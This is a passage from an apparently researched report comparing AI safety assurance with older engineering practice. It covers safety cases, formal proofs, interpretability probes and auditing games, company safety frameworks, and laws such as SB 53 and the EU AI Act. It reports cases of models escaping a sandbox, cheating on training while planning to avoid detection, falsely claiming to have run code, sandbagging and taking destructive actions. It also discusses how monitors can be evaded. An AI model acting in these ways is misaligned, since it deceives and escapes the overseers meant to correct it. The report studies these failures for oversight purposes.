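Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than it seems, because Clymer also doubts that, for at least the next five years, companies will be able to give high assurance against extinction-level threats. He is more confident that they can give it for today's misuse risks, because developers can pay skilled people to attack their safeguards for thousands of hours and see what gets through. A company may therefore be able to make a strong case for its current safeguards but not an adequate one for a much more powerful model.

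Greenblatt accepts that a safety case for 5% risk would be easier to make than one for 0.25%, but he thinks it would probably still require security against the most capable states. He also doubts that failing to make it would change most companies' behaviour. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is slight evidence against his fifth premise, since it shows that a company will sometimes give up a release. However, he expects the pause needed for a strong safety case to last many years, which would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up one release.

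Researchers also disagree about whether writing safety cases is good for the people who write them. Greenblatt worries that anyone asked to argue that a model is safe will start looking for reasons to believe it, which is what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. He would rather companies published risk reports. Clymer also prefers risk reports for now, but says that working on safety cases improved his thinking. It made him consider failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen in use.

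Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires the developer to collect evidence of risk throughout development. They add that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered "risk cases" and rejected them. Anthropic has adopted the name Greenblatt prefers, and its August report has a section on ways the argument could be wrong. But the company has an interest in finding that the risk is low whatever the document is called, so outside review still matters.

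### Formal proof as evidence

A mathematical proof would avoid some of these problems because it can cover every case, not just the tested ones. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would combine a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a formal safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets it. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens.

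Bloomfield and Rushby treat the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they found elsewhere, but say it covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, a check that the requirements cover every hazard, or the overall assurance case. In their experience, these are the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. Without hazard analysis, a system could meet its specification and still make a pathogen that nobody had thought to prohibit.

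Andrew Dickson has raised more basic objections. A proof applies to a mathematical description, so it protects people only as far as the description matches the world. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, and the proof did not reduce the rest.

For the most serious AI risks, he argues, nobody can build a good enough description. To prove that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is harmless, researchers might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to check that the actual machine matched the one in the proof.

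A published reply argues that Dickson attacked a much more ambitious plan than Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, because stopping a machine from making listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That is a fair answer for known dangers, but it helps much less with a new virus, or with a chatbot whose answers somebody might use in ways the developer can't foresee.

Dickson argued that AI would help with proofs, but that building the models and specifications would remain the harder part. Consistent with that, AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but engineers still have to write the specifications.

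Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to have difficulty with large neural networks. Formal proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that Mythos 5.1 escaped in testing. A proof that a sandbox blocks all unauthorised access would be strong evidence in a control argument, provided the specification covered every route out. The proof wouldn't show that the model was honest or that it couldn't persuade a member of staff to help it.

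### The barriers that matter most

Cost does not seem to be the main barrier for the largest developers. Anthropic wrote several reports in under a year, and a trial of STPA would take a few people a few months. The effort can still discourage publication. Clymer thinks developers could already write comprehensive safety cases for current models, but that publishing them is more work than it's worth. AI companies could also address a lack of skills by hiring safety engineers from older industries.

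For much more powerful models, the hardest barrier is lack of evidence. Software developers often struggled to specify what they wanted, but once they had a specification, they could test or prove that the code met it. An AI developer can write "the model must not secretly sabotage research" and still have no reliable way to show that a capable model complies. Greenblatt's second premise is based on this problem, which more money or better-trained staff would not necessarily solve within four years.

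Companies can make a plausible safety case for today's models, and the greater barrier is that no outside body has to approve it. METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It could publish that finding but, unlike Britain's offshore regulator, had no authority to withhold approval.

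## Interpretability at AI companies

If testing can't rule out sabotage by a model, its developer might examine the model's internals instead. Anthropic does this partly because a clever enough model could keep its intentions from showing in either its behaviour or its written reasoning. Several developers have also built interpretability tools that need little compute to catch dangerous requests as users make them. However, there seems to be no public case of an interpretability finding stopping a release.

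### Probes, features and circuits

For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether one property is present, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers train it on labelled examples. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If an activation were just (2, −1, 3) and the weights were (0.5, 1, 1), the score would be 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. The probe can then average the scores across all tokens and flag the text if the average is above a threshold.

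*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores across tokens. If ten harmful tokens score 3 each and every harmless token scores −1, the average is 1 in a 20-token prompt but almost −1 in a 10,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the harmful passage. Probes that use the highest score instead of the average did better on long prompts.

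A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It learns a large set of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Anthropic's researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern this way. A person or, often, another AI model then has to work out what each feature represents.

Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. If a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the map might show a feature for Texas leading to the answer "Austin".

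| Method | What it produces | Work for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property | Retrain a small classifier, often on the same examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Train a new autoencoder and describe its features |
| Circuit tracing | A map of the steps behind one answer | Find the features again, then study each prompt |

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues' probes matched the accuracy of language models used as classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sparse autoencoders require expensive training before researchers can learn anything from them. Circuit tracing takes time for every prompt. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers said that it took a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

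### Probes in live monitoring

Google has added probes that detect misuse to the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model handled 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone.

Anthropic does something similar for Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which takes the probe's score into account when deciding whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the older Opus 4.8. These classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 would give attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. The probe is therefore part of Anthropic's case for releasing the model to the public,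 and a high score can change which model answers a request.

Smaller developers can build probes too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one from five researchers at Reflection AI, a company that trains its own models. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as the model it monitors. Running it on one extra processor slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 people using the model at once. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that reads the text, when each was set to flag no more than 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations.

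That is a large improvement on earlier probes, which usually did worse than language models when used alone, though *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) had already reported preliminary tests in which probes beat much larger monitors. But the figure probably makes the task look easier than it is, because it excludes the most ambiguous requests. An AI judge labelled the passages by working through questions about the company's cyber policy and left a passage unlabelled if it couldn't reach a clear answer. The researchers scored the probe only on labelled passages.

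It is also unclear how well probes withstand attackers who know about them. Alfano and colleagues estimate that their probe would have cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. But they replayed recorded attacks, so the attackers could not adapt. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who could.

### Interpretability before a release

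Anthropic has published the most about using interpretability to assess models before release. In February 2026 it called its use of circuit tracing, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6 an experiment. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The company has since relied more on natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Each description is judged by how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed it considering how to avoid detection. The method also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

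For Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used these descriptions to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations seemed to represent. It mostly examined conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that the new version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code in that session. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

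Anyone reading the conversation could have worked out that the claim was false. The method added evidence that the model had represented the claim as false when making it, which distinguishes a lie from a mistake. Anthropic listed ten such patterns, including awareness of wrongdoing and reasoning about a harmful action that the model seemed to have already decided to take. The company said that earlier models had shown similar problems and that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment.

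Such a comparison can show that a model is no worse than the last one, but not that the last one was safe. In its account of the analysis, Anthropic also did not say what finding would have counted as a failure. All the activations came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, so the analysis didn't directly examine the version customers received.

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a worrying finding with no visible effect on a release. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve users' goals, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still released the model, though the finding may have led to changes it hasn't described, and ordinary tests had already revealed the behaviour itself.

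Interpretability also has a limited place in Anthropic's wider safety argument. In its August risk report, the company gives four reasons for thinking that its models do not have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and two arguments about training. It uses the analysis of model internals mainly to check whether the alignment assessment is reliable.

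### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were worth the effort. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar examples, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards).

A classifier built from a few sparse autoencoder features should have handled the new jailbreaks well if the autoencoder had found the concepts the model really uses. But a single feature couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 features could, but on the unfamiliar data they did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

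The autoencoder did help the team notice that some harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

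Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority because of this and similar work. They had invested heavily in the technique, which makes their negative result more convincing. But one classification task doesn't settle whether the technique is useful, since a probe can only detect something a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders might still help researchers discover problems they weren't looking for.

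### Looking for planted flaws

Auditing games test that kind of discovery. One group trains a hidden flaw into a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early game, three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly pursuing high scores from its training process. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. In another game in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

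Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The investigator tried each set of tools 16 times on each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

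With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. The tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

Tools that used the model's internals helped on one of the easier groups of models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes provided a useful clue. In one group of models, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them. Two of the tools that only prompted the model found it in 15 of 16.

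The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might make better use of the same clues. The test may have been too easy in another way, because deliberately planting a behaviour can leave clearer traces than ordinary training does.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in real models, rather than in models with planted flaws, and test possible causes by editing the prompt. Google's Gemma model, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. An investigation cost about $1 to $2.

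The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

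The experiment used two fairly small models and did not let the agent change their activations, which ruled out some methods of finding causes. Predicting the effect of an edited prompt is also a different task from catching a lie. Still, the newer tools have replaced sparse autoencoders in much of Anthropic's work, although they have not yet been shown to reliably explain why a model does something.

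### The parallel with formal methods

Interpretability resembles formal methods in several ways. For example, many of its tools are still research prototypes. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of sparse autoencoders and activation oracles too long and noisy for their investigator, and had to add several stages of filtering. Coverity's developers had a similar problem with reports that were correct but not useful to customers.

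Work on one model also doesn't automatically carry over to the next. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of Mythos Preview. Researchers have to check whether an old result still holds for a new model, just as developers have to recheck a proof after changing the code. Probes need much less upkeep, because developers can run the same labelled conversations through the new model and train another small classifier.

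The early spread of probes fits the history of lightweight software checks. A probe detects one kind of problem, works while the model is running and saves the company money on monitoring straight away. Like Infer, it gives much weaker assurance than researchers had hoped for. For example, a probe can detect a request for help with a cyberattack without anyone understanding how the model would carry it out.

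Probes also avoid only part of the specification bottleneck. A company can collect examples of cyberattacks and write a policy that separates them from legitimate security work, though the borderline cases are difficult. But nobody has a large set of genuine examples of models secretly working against their developers. Researchers can plant such behaviour in a model and train a probe to detect it, but they can't be sure genuine cases would look the same inside the model.

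Interpretability differs from neglected software safety practices in other respects. Specialists may be scarce in the wider industry, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ teams of them. The work has scientific value and helps fix faults that customers would notice, such as answers in the wrong language. Companies adopted probes even though no law appears to require interpretability before a release.

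AI is also taking over some of the work. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to design a probe that outperformed the standard ones. Anthropic has an AI investigator read the descriptions of activations. But when Karvonen and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for their three tools overnight, it couldn't make any of them useful for the task.

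Formal proofs and interpretability differ mainly in how well they work. Most software companies don't pay for proofs, even though a proof gives a strong guarantee about the code it covers, while leading AI companies pay for interpretability without getting a comparable guarantee. Anthropic's reluctance to base release decisions on interpretability findings is therefore poor evidence that it is neglecting a proven method. If a tool often misleads its users, requiring a company to stop a release whenever the tool gives a warning could block safe models and, worse, make a clean result look like proof of safety.

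### "Detection is not prevention"

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The institute advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

Detection can be the first step in prevention. A probe that detects an attack in progress lets the company block it, and a description that leads researchers to bad training data lets them remove the cause.

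This is a good reply for misuse, where the company knows what to do after an alarm, but it is weaker for misalignment. If researchers found signs that a model was scheming, they could retrain it until the signs disappeared, but that might only teach the model to scheme in a way their tools couldn't detect. Withholding the model while they looked for the cause would be safer, but Anthropic has not said which interpretability findings would make it do that.

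## Competition, voluntary commitments and law at AI companies

An AI company that withholds a model gives up sales, perhaps to a competitor that ran fewer tests. Software companies are under similar pressure to release early, which helps explain why many skip expensive checks. If this incentive barrier also exists at AI companies, they will probably make vague promises where firm ones would be costly, and weaken firm ones when keeping them becomes expensive. Researchers have looked for both patterns.

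### Twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept. A company scores higher if it writes that it "will" do something than if it writes that it "may".

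Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because of the standard, which the researchers call aspirational and which older industries took decades to reach.

A company that matched the best score on each of the 65 criteria would score 51% overall, nearly three times the median company's score. To illustrate with only two equally weighted criteria, if one company scored 80% and 0% and another scored 20% and 60%, both would average 40%. A company that matched the better score on each would average 70%.

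This figure helps separate two explanations for the low scores. If nobody knew how to fulfil a commitment, it would probably be missing at every company. If a competitor has already made the commitment, the others more likely left it out because of cost, other priorities or a wish to avoid being bound. The balance between these explanations differs across the four areas scored.

| Area | Median | Best peer on every criterion | Gap that copying would close | Points no company has earned |
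|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% | 11 | 72 |

Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The Emirati company G42 has a committee of managers responsible for AI risk, while ten of the other eleven companies scored zero on this measure. Only Anthropic clearly has an executive whose job is to oversee its safety framework. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, and appointing a risk officer does not require a scientific breakthrough.

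Every company scored below 25% on stating an acceptable level of risk that outsiders could check. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt existing governance practices, but that good methods for analysing risk may not exist yet. Incentives are a good explanation for the failure to adopt existing practices but a poor one for a lack of methods.

The 51% shows that companies can make these promises, but not that they can keep them. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise strict measures because it may never have to take them. Some leading companies have also broken promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them.

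The scores also measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company with careful private procedures and a short document scores poorly. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. Their score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models and sharing information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

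The results fit an explanation based on incentives. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Eleven companies had published nothing that counted towards protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.

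A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. The scores are based only on what companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its security measures secret. In addition, the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions, partly because the commitments' wording makes it hard to say what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

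High scores can also mislead, since the 92% average for marking AI-generated audio and images includes companies that made neither and passed automatically. The study also cannot show how much the companies would have done without signing the commitments. It is good evidence that the White House obtained promises without a way to check them, but weaker evidence of how many the companies kept.

### Changes that companies did not announce

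A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. For eight pairs, the company had published an account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn what had changed.

Google DeepMind's safety framework included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version removed that figure and referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement of the new version described the capability levels as "sharpened".

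Zhu counted 392 material changes in the eight pairs. In 64% of cases, the account did not tell readers which commitment had changed and in what direction. In 30%, it did not mention even the general type of commitment. Companies disclosed strengthened commitments more often than weakened ones. By the stricter standard, they left 70% of weakened commitments unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

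Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments, across all twelve pairs, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, which companies added while loosening old ones. Including them lowers the share to about 48%. We can't tell from these counts whether the additions were worth as much as the losses.

A serious weakness of the method is that Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round, and different Claude models checked a sample. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, though their overall rates were similar. An unannounced change is also not evidence of deceit, because a company may describe only the changes it considers important. It may also loosen a threshold because it has learned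 that the old one made no sense.

Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies of its safety policy showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, in which Zhu found 56 weakened, removed or relocated commitments, 4 strengthened ones and 26 new ones. In one unannounced change, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

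### Pause pledges and competitors

In the most controversial change in version 3.0, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, published extensive reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development. Version 2.2 had already included a milder form of this argument, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the overall risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit how large the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

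The adoption rule helps show when this argument works. A pause is expensive for a company, and the claim is that it reduces risk very little, so Δp is close to zero. That can be true of misuse. If three companies sell equally capable models and a terrorist needs only one, a company that withdraws its model barely reduces the risk.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose each of three companies has a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one company stops, the combined chance falls from about 3% to about 2%, provided the other two don't take more risks as a result. The argument is also weak for a company with a clear lead, since its competitors can't yet offer an equivalent model.

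Other companies have made similar exceptions. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much a release adds to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a harmful scenario possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such clauses by pointing out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if companies measure themselves against each other, one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

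In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+, and its reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts on pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or stop development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. According to the institute, all of these proposals require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone can verify. No company has offered to pause first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause.

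Companies that feared the technology but would lose too much by stopping alone would make proposals like these, and so would companies that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up. Support for laws that bind every company would be better evidence of sincerity. The institute's reviewers judged that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified.

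The grades combine the opinions of seven reviewers, who chose their own weights and used evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models, because its customers can add the safety controls they need. That argument is fair for ordinary business risks but less convincing for misuse, since a customer who wants to cause harm won't add safety controls.

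### Barriers reported by AI practitioners

The frameworks show what companies are willing to write down. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, mostly based on interviews, of people who build AI products. The most common tasks in those studies were testing for unfair treatment of different groups, making models' decisions explainable and keeping records, so the review is only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or sabotage.

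Software engineers would recognise many of these problems. In more than 120 of the studies, people lacked the expertise or training they needed. Some people using fairness tools applied every available measure without understanding what each one meant. Others trusted charts from interpretability tools too much and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour. More than 100 studies found that guidance and tools were too general for the specific product. Practitioners wanted checks that fitted into their existing work, much as developers at Facebook and Google had.

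More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams had too few people and faced deadlines they had not set. Leaders objected when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less capacity for it than large companies.

This is more direct evidence of an incentive barrier than the surveys on formal methods, because these practitioners were describing their own employers. They still have a reason to complain, since few people think their own team has enough staff. The reviewers also counted studies rather than companies, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing, so some of the findings they counted were their own.

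Adoption grew despite the barriers. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them. Since 2023, studies have increasingly found dedicated jobs, standard procedures and routine use of the same tools. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

Law seems to have helped. Practitioners often persuaded their managers by pointing to current or expected rules. Those in Europe were consistently more aware of the issues, which many attributed to the EU's data protection law. In each of four surveys, practitioners ranked privacy as their top concern, and it is also the subject on which companies had faced the strictest rules for longest. People in regulated companies may worry about privacy for other reasons, but the pattern is what one would expect if legal duties can overcome an incentive barrier.

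Deng and colleagues also found that relying on rules could turn documentation into a box-ticking exercise where staff had too little time. The Nimrod safety case failed because it had become such an exercise.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to a summary of the bill hosted by CalMatters. They must also assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, and the state must create a system for reporting critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

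The law requires a company to follow its framework as well as disclose it, but the company writes the framework itself. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model, and another writes that it "may" invite them. If neither brings in outside experts, only the first has clearly broken its commitment, so cautious lawyers would recommend the word "may".

Zhu's data do not show that the law has had this effect so far. Weakened commitments made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards, while the share of silent changes rose from 60% to 67%. Neither difference means much, because the data cover only three revisions before the law and five after it. The law requires a company to justify a material change within 30 days, but the company can do so without listing each commitment it altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a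 list.

The fine is small for companies of this size. In the running example, a practice costs $4 million and is worth $2 million to the company. If the company were certain to pay a $1 million fine for skipping it, the practice would be worth $3 million, still less than it costs. In reality, nobody might notice the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stronger rules, but the weakness it describes is real. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

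California came close to having a much stronger law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as a blanket restriction out of step with the speed of technological change. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that its replacement, SB 53, became weaker still after the technology industry lobbied. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*.

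Supporters of the narrower approach reasonably argue that detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be out of date, and that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to gather evidence, with companies choosing their own practices and publishing the evidence behind them while public bodies check their claims. The report still recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and get more information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

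AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. It compares California's law with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which likewise rely on frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

In 2026, California's first AI safety law turned out not to cover the hack involving OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Assure Act, a bill proposed in December, would place outside safety auditors in the major AI companies. It would also cover more companies and the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill would directly address the lack of checking, but it is only a proposal.

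### The European rules

The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law by making evaluation itself a legal duty, whatever a company has promised. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is optional, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must explain why they consider its risks acceptable. This is close to requiring a safety case, although the company can release the model without waiting for anyone to accept its explanation.

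| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company chooses the content, publishes it and must follow it | The content has to meet set criteria, and the AI Office receives a copy |
| Changes to the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days | A review at least every 12 months, and each update to the AI Office within five business days |
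| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Enforcement | California's attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Approval before release | No | No |

The size of the European fine could change a company's decision. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, far more than most tests cost. The fine's effect depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to impose it and has staff who can tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one. A company that updates its framework must explain how and why the framework changed, but Zhu argues that a general description can satisfy even this rule.

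Neither set of rules appears to require interpretability, and neither requires advance approval, which Britain's offshore rules do. Governments can still overrule a developer quickly by other means. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order was an export-control directive citing national security. But a company can't plan its testing around an emergency order as it could around a published standard, because it doesn't know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government.

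### How AI companies differ from ordinary software firms

Very few companies build the most capable models. This should make regulation easier than it was for software, which thousands of firms produce, or for American offshore drilling, where installations far outnumbered inspectors. A regulator could read a safety case from each of a dozen developers. Having so few developers should also make agreements easier to reach, though the conditions attached to the pause proposals show that even a few rivals can distrust each other.

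Many people at AI companies care about safety, and several of the companies were founded partly because of it. This concern can lead a company to give up money, as when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 after refusing unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Makers of office software seldom face such a choice, and their staff rarely join to prevent a disaster.

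Employees' concern has less effect if they can't safely express it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. Eight of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 10% or less on such protections. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe people burning out or moving to better-funded work. A safety practice that depends on committed individuals may end when they leave, as happened where formal methods relied on a single enthusiast.

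AI companies also attract far more attention than most software suppliers. Outsiders score their frameworks, track their edits and publish rankings. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its index was affecting discussions inside the companies. Five of the nine companies completed the latest survey, whereas at first there had been little interest. Tegmark has an interest in believing that the index matters, but companies competing for a small pool of researchers plausibly do care about a public grade. Such pressure works best on what outsiders can see, so a company may improve its documents more than its decisions.

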